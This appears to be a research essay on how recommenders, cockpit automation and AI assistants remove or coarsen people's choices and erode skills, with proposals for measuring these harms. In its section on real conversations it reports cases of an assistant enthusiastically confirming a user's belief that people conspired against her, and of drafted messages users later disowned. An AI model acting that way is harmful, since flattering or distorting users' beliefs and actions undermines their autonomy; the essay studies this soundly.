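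DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) reports that Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026. An appeal court upheld the ruling requiring Meta to offer chronological feeds on 10 March, and Meta planned to challenge it further, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026). The appeal did little to test the legal argument because, by Bits of Freedom's account in PrivacyWeb's *Waar staat Bits of Freedom met hun juridische gevecht voor de keuzevrijheid*, Meta withdrew all its substantive objections one working day before the hearing. The ruling applies only in the Netherlands, although the law covers the whole European Union.

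The professional auditors who checked whether Meta complied with the Act had reached a different conclusion from the court. They inspected Facebook and Instagram and found that users could select and change their preferred option at any time, and that the control was "directly and easily accessible" (quoted in *Beyond the Checkbox*, 2026). The paper criticises such audits for overlooking how people experience the controls. The auditors would have seen the problem within a minute if they had chosen the other feed, closed the app and opened it again.

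The Act could apply to feedback buttons too. Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote the TikTok study, argues in Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) that a button that doesn't work as labeled is a dark pattern and violates the Act. The Dutch case partly supports him, because the court also considered whether a choice lasted. But Meta's reset happened every time, while TikTok's topics came back in only some tests, and only after the accounts had started watching them again.

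### Loops between suggestions and habits

People choose partly from what a recommender suggests, and the recommender then learns from those choices. This can narrow their choices even if neither the company nor the user intends it.

Suppose a traveller would book morning flights 30% of the time if left to herself. Her assistant always suggests the time of day that she has booked more often, and she accepts its suggestion a fraction *a* of the time. Otherwise she follows her own taste. If most of her past flights were in the evening, her share of morning flights settles at 0.3(1 − *a*). If most were in the morning, perhaps because of an old job, it settles at

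*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.6, these shares are 12% and 72%. Both patterns sustain themselves, so a few early bookings can give two travellers with the same taste opposite habits. The assistant would book any flight they asked for, so they still have every option. But their choices have become coarser, because their bookings depend less on what they want and more on their history.

The result depends on how often the traveller accepts suggestions and how the assistant chooses them. If she accepts fewer than about 29%, mornings make up less than half of her new bookings, so the assistant eventually switches to suggesting evenings. If the assistant suggests mornings in proportion to how often she has booked them, instead of always suggesting the more common choice, the morning share of her bookings eventually returns to 30%, as long as she sometimes follows her own taste.

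Published simulations are more elaborate but have the same weakness. Curmei and colleagues cite several, including a 2018 one by Chaney and colleagues, and say that effects such as homogenisation, in which people's choices become more alike, depend on the simulation's assumptions about how people behave. A simulation can therefore show that a loop is possible, but we need field data to know how strong it is.

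The recommender's side of the loop responds strongly and quickly to what a user watches. In the TikTok study, each account searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it, and then watched every video on that topic in its feed and skipped the rest. Over the next 200 videos, sports betting made up 44.5% of the feed, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything. But Liu and colleagues also found that a topic never took up more than half of the recommendations on YouTube, however many videos about it the accounts had watched. The "Not interested" results show that users can also reverse the recommender's response quickly, at least if they know about the button and keep using it.

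There is less evidence on whether recommendations change people. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026), an observational study of social media users, concluded that feeds can make people's language more alike by repeatedly showing them the same topics and styles. Someone who adopts a feed's vocabulary has changed, but can still choose as widely as before.

However, Dean and colleagues cite older field studies in which personalisation had little effect on political polarisation, and others in which it increased the variety of what people consumed. They add that these studies compared personalised feeds with cable news or well-known publishers. A feed can offer more variety than one television channel and still offer less than it would if it gave more weight to what its users asked for.

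## Whether unused control decays in cockpits and other skilled work

Recommendations may change what people ask for, but automation can also change what they are able to do. An airline pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly by hand at any time. But if she has hardly done so for years, she may have lost some of the skill, and the aircraft may no longer go quite where she wants, which is a form of coarsening. Some aircraft also remove choices, because their computers block dangerous commands.

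### Limits that pilots can and can't override

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. One limit is on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and the aircraft starts to fall. On modern Airbus airliners, the flight computers normally keep the angle of attack below the stalling point, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

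Boeing chose a softer limit for its 777. The controls get harder to move as the aircraft nears the edge of its flight envelope, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it. If availability is a matter of degree, as Côté argues, the extra force partly removes the option of exceeding the limit, much as a fee partly removes the option of taking the 9:10 flight.

One argument for a hard limit is that it takes little away from the pilot. No airline pilot has a reason to stall an aircraft full of passengers, so she is unlikely to need the option she loses. The limit may even give her more control. If she has to climb away from a hillside, she can pull the stick fully back and get close to the steepest climb the wing allows. With a soft limit, she has to judge by feel how far she can pull without stalling.

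The main objection is that designers can't foresee every emergency. Limits on how sharply an aircraft can pull up protect its structure, but a pilot about to hit another aircraft might sensibly risk bending the wings. Suppose pilots try to exceed a limit 100 times, 95 by mistake and 5 for a good reason. A hard limit stops all 100, while a soft limit that stops 80% of the mistakes lets through the other 19 and all 5 justified attempts. If each mistake does as much damage as a justified attempt prevents, the hard limit is clearly better.

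The 5 justified attempts also help only if the pilot flies skilfully beyond the limit, which she has probably never practised. An override is less useful when its users are out of practice, so lost skill strengthens the case for hard limits. Pilots also need to understand what they are overriding. Buijsman and colleagues mention the Boeing 737 Max accidents, in which the crews had switches that could cut out the system pushing the nose down but didn't know what was failing or how to correct it.

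Hard limits have a weakness too. The computers need reliable measurements to calculate where the limit is, so a sensor fault can remove the protection.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

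The captain was resting, and two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet on autopilot. At 2:10:05, the speed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. Without reliable speeds, the computers also dropped the protection against stalling. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. From 2:10:51, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

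The link from action to outcome held for the first part of this sequence. BEA found that the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs throughout, and that the aircraft responded as expected until it left its flight envelope. The link from goal to action failed because the crew, who wanted to keep flying, didn't recognise the stall and so never took the action that might have ended it.

The cockpit displays and warnings made this harder. Many messages appeared, but none indicated that the measured speeds disagreed. The flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, disappeared and returned several times, and sometimes showed a command to raise the nose. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so lowering the nose could set it off again. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded to the returning warning by pulling up.

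The hard limit may also have contributed. The BEA thinks the pilot may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, without fully realising that the protection had gone. On a conventional aircraft, pilots have to pull back further to hold altitude as the speed drops, so they can feel a stall coming. The certification authorities had accepted the A330 without this cue because its computers guarded against stalls. Once that protection was gone, the pilots still lacked the cue, and with too little thrust the aircraft could slow down and stall without anyone touching the stick.

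The accident is weak evidence that automation erodes skill, although the pilot at the controls had landed only once in the previous 30 days, during which he flew 61 hours. BEA found that neither copilot had any in-flight training in handling the aircraft manually at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there, so they had never learned the skills they would have had to lose. They had practised stalls in a simulator, but at around 10,000 feet and with the warning expected.

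Recent practice didn't save them either. The pilot at the controls had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed four months earlier, but BEA thought such exercises were too predictable to prepare crews for the surprise of a real failure. Other crews who had lost their airspeed readings had also often doubted the stall warning or failed to apply the right procedure, though they had not strayed far from their flight path.

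### Which flying skills fade

Experiments are a better way to find out whether skills fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (climbing away without landing) in a full flight simulator. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter in a real flight, such as being more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

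All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in flying by hand without a flight director, but only two still practised it even sometimes. None still practised navigating by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. The table shows how often they made significant errors.

| Task | Kind of skill | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course during the arrival | Hand and eye | 2% |
| Holding altitude during the arrival | Hand and eye | 10% |
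| Holding speed during the arrival | Hand and eye | 15% |
| Reaching a radio beacon | Navigation | 6% |
| Setting the final approach course | Navigation | 25% |
| Flying the right heading after a missed approach | Navigation | 38% |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the approach | Navigation | 44% |
| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | Diagnosis | 75% |

The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, although they missed up to 38% of their speed targets during the hectic missed approach. Even with the autopilot on, they missed 8% of speed targets during the arrival. They did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the flight by radio beacon without any of the errors Casner and colleagues counted.

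The pilots generally noticed when an instrument failed, but noticing was often not enough. All 16 remarked on the faulty altimeter, yet five didn't check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others.

In another test, Casner and colleagues blocked the airspeed system, roughly as ice had done on Air France 447. All but one of the pilots followed the false reading until a stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, the opposite of what the Air France copilot did, but only five added thrust. Half solved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the rest had between 4 and 13. They were flying near an airport in an experiment, so they probably had less reason to be startled than a crew over the Atlantic at night.

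The table can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because they hadn't taken the same test earlier in their careers. Finding the right point on a chart may also be harder than holding an altitude. But the pattern matches the results of a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had mostly kept their well-learned control of the aircraft, but their memory for procedures had got significantly worse.

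Attention may explain part of this. Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had wandered off the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, and 5% when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and had more stall warnings after the airspeed indication failed (correlation 0.76). Perhaps these pilots had stopped following what the computer did and so lost the ability to do it themselves. But the study had only 16 pilots and no earlier tests, so they may also have always been less attentive.

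### Recent practice and long careers

Finer measurements suggest that hand-flying gets a little worse too. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline. In a simulator, they flew an approach with one engine out and a crosswind, without autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Low cloud then hid the runway, so they had to climb away. Examiners rated 78% of the pilots as flying well and 22% as tolerable but clearly weaker.

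A pilot's total flying hours did not predict any aspect of performance. Pilots with long experience on less automated aircraft used the controls more smoothly in parts of the exercise, but did not fly more accurately. The pilots had flown an average of only three approaches by hand in the past month, and those who had flown more kept their speed steadier on the simulated approach. After allowing for total hours, this recent practice accounted for about 19% of the differences between pilots in speed control (a correlation of 0.44).

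This doesn't prove that more practice would have made the weaker pilots better. Pilots who fly well by hand may enjoy it more and so choose to do it more often. Ebbatson also checked dozens of measures, so some of the weaker links probably arose by chance. On the other hand, all the pilots had just passed their annual check, which probably made the differences between them smaller than usual.

Haslbeck and Hörmann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) compared pilots whose jobs gave them different amounts of practice. It tested 126 randomly selected airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets on an approach flown by hand without a flight director. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path. Recent practice again predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did. *Stirring the Pot*, Haslbeck and Hörmann's later analysis of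 how pilots move the stick, also linked skill to recent practice, especially in long-haul fleets.

A pilot's assignment to short-haul or long-haul flights depends less on whether she likes flying by hand, so the objection about enthusiasts applies less to this comparison. But the comparison is better evidence about the effects of little practice than of automation. Both groups flew with autopilots, but the short-haul pilots made 16 or 17 landings a month and the long-haul pilots two or three. Long-haul pilots would land rarely even without autopilots.

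### Practising with the automation off

If recent practice maintains skills, pilots should sometimes turn off the automation even when it works. American guidance now recommends this. *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued and lists as active, gives airlines recommended practices for flying by hand, managing automation and monitoring the flight. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that the draft circular suggested more opportunities for manual flying, and that the FAA was concerned about persistent weaknesses in how crews manage automation.

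*AC 120-123*, a post by bLizZuE on a pilots' forum, quotes the circular of that name as encouraging pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. The quoted passage also recommends practising with different combinations of autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle, including all three off. That fits the evidence from Casner and colleagues, who thought that following a flight director by hand was probably not enough to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp.

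However, turning off these three systems doesn't give pilots much practice in the skills that had faded most. A pilot can fly by hand for an hour while the flight computer tracks her position and a map displays it. Casner and colleagues suggest practising navigation and diagnosis separately, perhaps on computer-based simulators. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation more actively, but they question how well people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

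Practising on real flights has its own risks. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand in good weather. The pilot couldn't keep the approach stable, and the aircraft landed hard and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators concluded that inadequate manual flying skill had contributed significantly. Many of the pilots Ebbatson interviewed saw a dilemma, because turning the automation off raises their workload and the risk of errors, but leaving it on lets their skills decay.

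So an off switch is not enough to keep a human in control. The pilot also needs practice for the switch to be useful, and that practice takes simulator time or makes flights slightly less smooth. A rule such as "keep a human override" requires only the switch, and on the prevention-only view the pilot has lost nothing as long as it works.

### Skills that AI users lose or never learn

Evidence from other kinds of work is similar but less direct. Buijsman and colleagues collect several examples. Financial professionals interviewed by Wessel in 2023 reported that the more they relied on AI, the less they knew about their customers' data and about how to do their tasks without it. Dowling and Leech found in 2014 that auditors who had mainly worked with decision-support software were less able to perform audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. The auditor study is stronger evidence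 because people can misjudge their own skills in either direction. However, firms that rely on such software may also train or recruit differently, which could explain the difference.

Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI systems. They call this metacognitive deskilling and distinguish it from losing the knowledge itself. A doctor who still makes the right diagnosis but no longer trusts it may give way to a wrong suggestion from the machine. She can still overrule it, and knows enough to do so, but her knowledge has less effect on what happens to the patient. Lower confidence isn't always a loss, though, because a doctor who was too sure of herself may have learned something from seeing the machine catch her mistakes.

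People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In a 2024 study by Darvishi and colleagues, an AI tool helped students give better feedback on one another's work. When the researchers took the tool away, the students' comments became shorter, more generic and less relevant. Buijsman and colleagues note that this isn't quite deskilling, because the study didn't look at long-term effects. The drop also doesn't show by itself that the tool had held the students back, since people usually do worse without a useful tool. Testing that would require comparing them with students who had practised without it for just as long.

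A beginning programmer with a coding assistant might finish every exercise and still be unable to find a mistake in a program. She would be more like the Air France copilots, who had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, than the veteran 747 pilots. The veterans kept their hand-flying skills because they had learned them thoroughly before automation took over, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots get less basic training. People who use an assistant from their first day at work may have no such skill to fall back on.

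### How reliance builds up

Skills fade when people stop practising, and people stop practising partly because relying on a machine becomes a habit. Oberman models how this habit could grow. Let *e* be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the assistant's advice. After each round of advice,

next *e* = (1 − *d*)*e* + *h*(1 − *e*)

where *d* is the share of existing reliance that fades in each round, and *h* is how strongly the advice builds new reliance. The first term is the reliance that remains from before. The second is new reliance, which can come only from the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice.

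Suppose *h* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.05, and a traveller starts by following none of her assistant's advice. After one round, she follows it 10% of the time. After two rounds, the share is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90, or 18.5%, and after ten it is about 54%. Growth slows down because there is less independent behaviour left to convert and more reliance to fade. It stops when the two effects cancel, where *de* = *h*(1 − *e*). Solving for *e* gives

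*e* = *h*/(*h* + *d*)

which here is 0.10/0.15, or two thirds.

With these numbers, reliance fades more slowly than it grows. The traveller gets halfway to her final level of two thirds in five rounds. If the assistant stopped building reliance once she was at that level, so that *h* fell to zero, her reliance would take 14 rounds to drop to one third. Doubling *d* to 0.10, perhaps by prompting her to choose for herself now and then, would lower the final level from two thirds to one half.

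In Oberman's model, a message can build reliance even if it recommends what the person would have done anyway. If the assistant keeps proposing the 9:10 to a traveller who wants the 9:10, she books what she would have booked without it, but she may gradually stop checking.

Oberman calls the equation "deliberately a caricature". It has the simplest form that allows growth and decay, and the values of *h* and *d* here are illustrative. A single number can't represent someone who trusts an assistant about fares but not about connections. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

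The equation describes reliance, and Oberman explicitly leaves skill loss out of it, although losing skill would lower what a person can achieve at any given level of reliance. Two pilots might leave the autopilot on for the same share of their flights, even though only one of them could easily take over. Oberman also points out that resetting the relationship between a person and an assistant would restore her earlier level of reliance, but not her earlier ability. The equation can therefore help explain why people stop practising, but we need studies like those of pilots to find out what they lose by stopping.

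### When a lost skill is no loss

As with the programmer and her coding assistant, losing a skill may not matter if the person and the machine do the job better together. That is often a good reason to use the machine, but a weaker reason to let the skill go. Suppose that pilots without automation would crash on 10 flights in every million. With automation, they crash on one flight per million while the system is working, but it disconnects unexpectedly on 20 flights. Pilots in good practice crash on one of those 20, and pilots out of practice crash on six. The total is then two crashes with practice and seven without. Automation saves lives in both cases, but keeping pilots in practice prevents another five crashes. The lost skill therefore counts as a loss if we compare out-of-practice pilots with pilots who have automation and still practise, but not if we compare them with pilots who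 have no automation.

How much time a person has when the machine fails also matters. If the travel assistant stopped working, a traveller who had forgotten how to compare fares could spend an evening relearning it or ring a travel agent. On Air France 447, only 46 seconds passed between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

It can also be hard to tell which skill is obsolete. None of the 747 pilots still practised navigating by radio beacon, though it draws on a skill they still need. Nearly all of them could still tune in a beacon and fly to it, but most were bad at keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next. They need to do that to notice when a flight computer is taking them the wrong way. Similarly, a programmer may never again need to write a routine from memory, but she still needs to understand code well enough to tell whether the assistant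 has written what she asked for.

One person can safely forget a skill if enough other people keep it. A company with a few programmers who can work without an AI assistant can call on them when the assistant fails. But if every company relies on the same few assistants and hires only people who learned with them, there may be nobody left to call on or to teach beginners.

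## How each harm could be measured

The study of 747 pilots couldn't show how much skill they had lost because it had no earlier results for comparison. Testing claims about AI assistants also requires such a comparison, along with a measure that detects the harm in question. Most existing measures miss one of the two harms or fail to distinguish between them.

### What existing measures register

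Reachability measures only removal. The coarsening version of the travel assistant would get a perfect score, like the lift whose buttons did nothing, because all eight flights can still come up. Testing whether any ratings could bring up a film also misses coarsening.

Empowerment reflects both harms but doesn't distinguish between them, because the traveller loses one bit in both the removal and coarsening versions. Reporting the formula's two terms separately would help only partly, because both shrink together as a random draw turns into removal.

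People's own ratings may miss both harms. In *The Illusion of Control*, people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked, and they often blamed themselves when the results surprised them. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) tested this again with 762 American adults, who browsed a Twitter feed with a working slider, a fake slider or no slider. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and only among people who used it, so fake controls may please people less than the earlier study suggested. But the fake slider didn't lower satisfaction either, so a satisfaction survey would not have exposed it.

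Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a measurable loss that people didn't notice. The AI company had its Claude models trade 69 employees' belongings in four parallel versions of a marketplace. In two versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides). Twenty-eight people had the stronger agent in one of these versions and the weaker agent in the other. Seventeen of them preferred the stronger agent's results and 11 preferred the weaker agent's, a split that could easily arise by chance.

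Benchmarks of assistants' behaviour avoid relying on users' opinions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which scores how well assistants support people's capacity to shape their own future, says that simple measures such as thumbs-up ratings are insufficient. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that models scored relatively low on protecting users' agency and thinking, and that an assistant can complete a task while taking over reasoning that the user needed to do. Every model failed the same planning criterion, so the paper recommends checking the scoring before attributing the failures to the models. Because these benchmarks only measure how an assistant behaves in a conversation, they can't show whether the user could still get what she wanted afterwards.

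### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring what happens to people. Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define a situation as disempowering to the extent that a person's beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

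A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user might ask what to write to her partner and get a complete script. That creates a potential for distorted action, whether or not the script expresses what she wants to tell him.

A small AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions separately in each remaining conversation, as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, such as emotional distress or treating the assistant as an authority.

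More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, and the screening kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. But one level is a large difference on a four-level scale, such as the difference between someone who regularly asks the assistant for moral verdicts and someone who trusts only the assistant's verdicts. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

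Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, an assistant enthusiastically confirmed a user's suspicion that people were conspiring against her. The rates of severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions were each between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Even at the low rate for distorted beliefs, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for them.

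The results varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret taking advice never return to tell the assistant.

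The researchers analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average, whichever kind of distortion was involved. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that users had judged or acted against their own values, and those signs often included expressions of regret. People seem to rate an assistant lower once they notice the harm. However, users didn't rate alternative replies, so those who gave a thumbs up might have liked a more careful answer even better.

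Ratings like these can influence future assistants, because developers train models partly on what people prefer. The researchers tested a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, on 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

The study leaves out deskilling both on principle and for practical reasons. On its account, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. The account also leaves out most removal, since even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts from his own values. Nor would it count the case of a traveller whose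 assistant openly refuses four flights. The study therefore mainly provides evidence about coarsening between what people want and what they do. It has no comparison group, so it can't show what these users would have believed or done without Claude.

### A test with assigned targets

The following test is a new proposal. Nobody has run it, and its figures are invented. Researchers would list outcomes that people might want and randomly assign each participant a few of them as targets. They would also randomly assign participants to work with or without the assistant, then check whether each person got their targets, for example by looking at the ticket if the target was a flight.

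Coverage is the share of targets that a person can attain at all, and precision is the success rate among those targets. A few expert testers would measure coverage by trying repeatedly to attain every target, using any request they could think of. Ordinary participants would then try the attainable targets, and their success rate would be the precision. Multiplying coverage by precision gives the overall success rate.

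The removal version of the travel assistant has 50% coverage and 100% precision, while the coarsening version has 100% coverage and 50% precision. Both have an overall success rate of 50%, so that rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

Assistants will often both remove choices and coarsen them. Suppose that without the assistant, every target is attainable and people succeed 80% of the time. With it, one target in ten becomes unattainable, and people succeed with the others 60% of the time. Overall success falls from 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80 to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

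Subtraction doesn't give a single answer to how much of this loss is removal. If we lower coverage first, success falls from 0.80 to 0.72, so removal accounts for 8 of the 26 points, or 31%. If we lower precision first, success falls to 0.60, and removal then accounts for only 6 points, or 23%. Logarithms solve this problem because they turn the product into a sum:

ln(0.80/0.54) = ln(1.0/0.9) + ln(0.8/0.6)

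0.393 = 0.105 + 0.288

Removal therefore accounts for about 27% of the loss and coarsening for about 73%, whichever we calculate first.

This is closely related to goal-attainment power. If every target takes equally long, the sum in Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 1 is the number of targets times the overall success rate. The loss in this example is then 0.57 bits. Removal accounts for 0.15 bits and coarsening for 0.42.

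Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, drew a similar distinction for AI models that generate images and text. Their producibility gap is how far the best result a model can produce falls short of the best possible one. Their steerability gap is how far the user's actual result falls short of the best the model can produce. To measure steerability alone, they showed people an image a model had made and gave them five attempts to get the same model to reproduce it.

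Across ten image models, other people judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. Since the models could produce every target, they coarsened people's choices without removing any.

Some of the improvement was probably luck. Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target. With the same number of attempts, the model achieved 52% as much improvement as people did. The test with assigned targets needs a similar check. An assistant that ignored every request and booked one of eight flights at random would still have 100% coverage and 12.5% precision, so precision is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would succeed by chance.

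Vafa and colleagues also restricted one model to fewer random seeds, the numbers that make its images vary. With fewer seeds, people could steer the model more accurately, but it could no longer come as close to some images. The two gaps can therefore move in opposite directions, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

### Lost skill or a blunt interface

Low precision may mean that the assistant's interface allows only coarse control, or that its user has forgotten how to do the task. To separate these causes, researchers could randomly assign people to use the assistant or practise without it for six months, then test everyone on new targets without the assistant.

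Suppose everyone succeeded 80% of the time at the start, and the practice group still does at the retest. If the assistant's users also score 80%, any shortfall they had while using it came from the interface. If they score only 65%, they have lost skill. But if everyone had started at 65%, the same retest scores would mean that only the practice group had learned anything.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a similar design for people who use AI to check claims. The design separates the tool's effect on performance during use from its effect on how well people later perform without it. Trattner recommends comparing the tool's users with people who practise unaided and with people who don't practise. In one invented example, later unaided accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after no practice. In that case,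 practising with AI improved later accuracy as much as practising without it, even if people are much more accurate with the tool than without it.

The retest needs new targets, or it may only measure what people remember. Researchers also have to account for people who drop out, because those who struggle without the assistant may be the most likely to leave. A difference too small to be statistically significant doesn't prove that the groups are equally skilled, so researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference they would treat as negligible.

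Existing experiments show why performance with an assistant is a poor guide to performance without it. In the logic puzzles used in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. But people chose whether to ask, so those who found the puzzles harder may have been more likely to do so.

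In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people with AI solved more of the first 12 problems than people without it. After the researchers took the AI away, the people who had used it solved fewer problems than the others and skipped more. The entry check may have exaggerated the gap, because people who couldn't do basic fractions could use the AI to pass it. More people also seem to have dropped out of the group without AI.

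Neither experiment shows what happens after months of use. Trattner cites a study in which doctors doing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, though other things may have changed over that time. Trattner also cites an experiment on decision-making in which people did better with AI and showed no later loss of skill, so we can't assume that the retest would always find a loss.

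### Whether people can take over

An override test would show whether people succeed when they try to correct the assistant. Researchers would have the assistant start towards the wrong outcome, such as a flight two hours too late. They would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about the mistake and ask them to fix it. The other half would have to notice it themselves.

Suppose 80 in 100 people get the right flight when told about the mistake, and 30 in 100 when not told. The override then works for most people who know they need it, and the 50-point gap comes from people who didn't notice the mistake or didn't try to fix it. A better override button would help them little, but a clear summary before payment might help a lot. If only 30 in 100 succeed even when told, the button itself needs improving.

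The success rate of people who step in unprompted can't separate these cases, because they are probably more attentive or skilled than the rest.

An override should also last as long as the person wants it to. Kaplan and colleagues found that this depended on the topic. When accounts that had been skipping a topic started watching it again, cooking returned in all five tests, fitness in four and sports betting in two. A test that ended after the first successful correction would miss these differences.

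### When a rare outcome counts as removed

Coverage depends on the minimum chance of success researchers require to count a target as attainable, so the same results can be divided differently between removal and coarsening. Suppose there are ten targets, and people succeed with each 80% of the time without the assistant. With it, they succeed 60% of the time with nine of them and 2% of the time with the tenth. If any chance above zero counts as attainable, coverage stays at 100%, precision falls to 54.2%, and coarsening accounts for the whole loss. If a target needs at least a 5% chance to count, coverage is 90%, precision is 60%, and removal accounts for about 27% of the loss.

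Heitzig and Potham give a goal a score of zero only if there is no chance of reaching it. No experiment can establish that the chance is exactly zero, although a mathematical model can assume it. If testers fail 20 times out of 20, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

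The best solution is to publish the success rate for every target and calculate the split between removal and coarsening at several thresholds. If most success rates are either fairly high or close to zero, the choice of threshold will hardly matter. If they are spread evenly down to zero, any division between the two harms is partly arbitrary.

### Whose goals, and compared with what

The list of targets has to come from outside the assistant. Vafa and colleagues took the targets for their steering test from the models' own output, so every target was attainable and the test could not detect removal. To measure producibility, they used images from other models. For a travel assistant, the list could come from trips people booked before they had the assistant. Giving common goals more weight than rare ones would show how much harm the assistant does in practice, while weighting all goals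 equally would show how much freedom it leaves.

Participants also have less at stake in an assigned goal than in a real one. A participant told to book the 9:10 flight may accept the 10:40, but she would argue if she had a funeral to attend. A bonus for success would give participants more reason to persist. Automated accounts have nothing at stake, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* notes that their simulated behaviour is often artificial and less varied than that of real users.

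A second group could write down their own goals before opening the assistant. This would show whether the assistant persuades them to want something else, which assigned targets can't reveal. But people may have already stopped wanting evening flights because their assistant never books them, and only assigned targets would reveal that loss.

The comparison group should use whatever people would have if the assistant didn't exist. This is harder to arrange once assistants are common. If an airline closes its telephone line because most customers now use assistants, customers without an assistant will do badly, and the assistant will look better than it is. Researchers could instead compare assistant users with customers from before the line closed, or from a country where it is still open. A third group with a different assistant would show which losses a better design could avoid.

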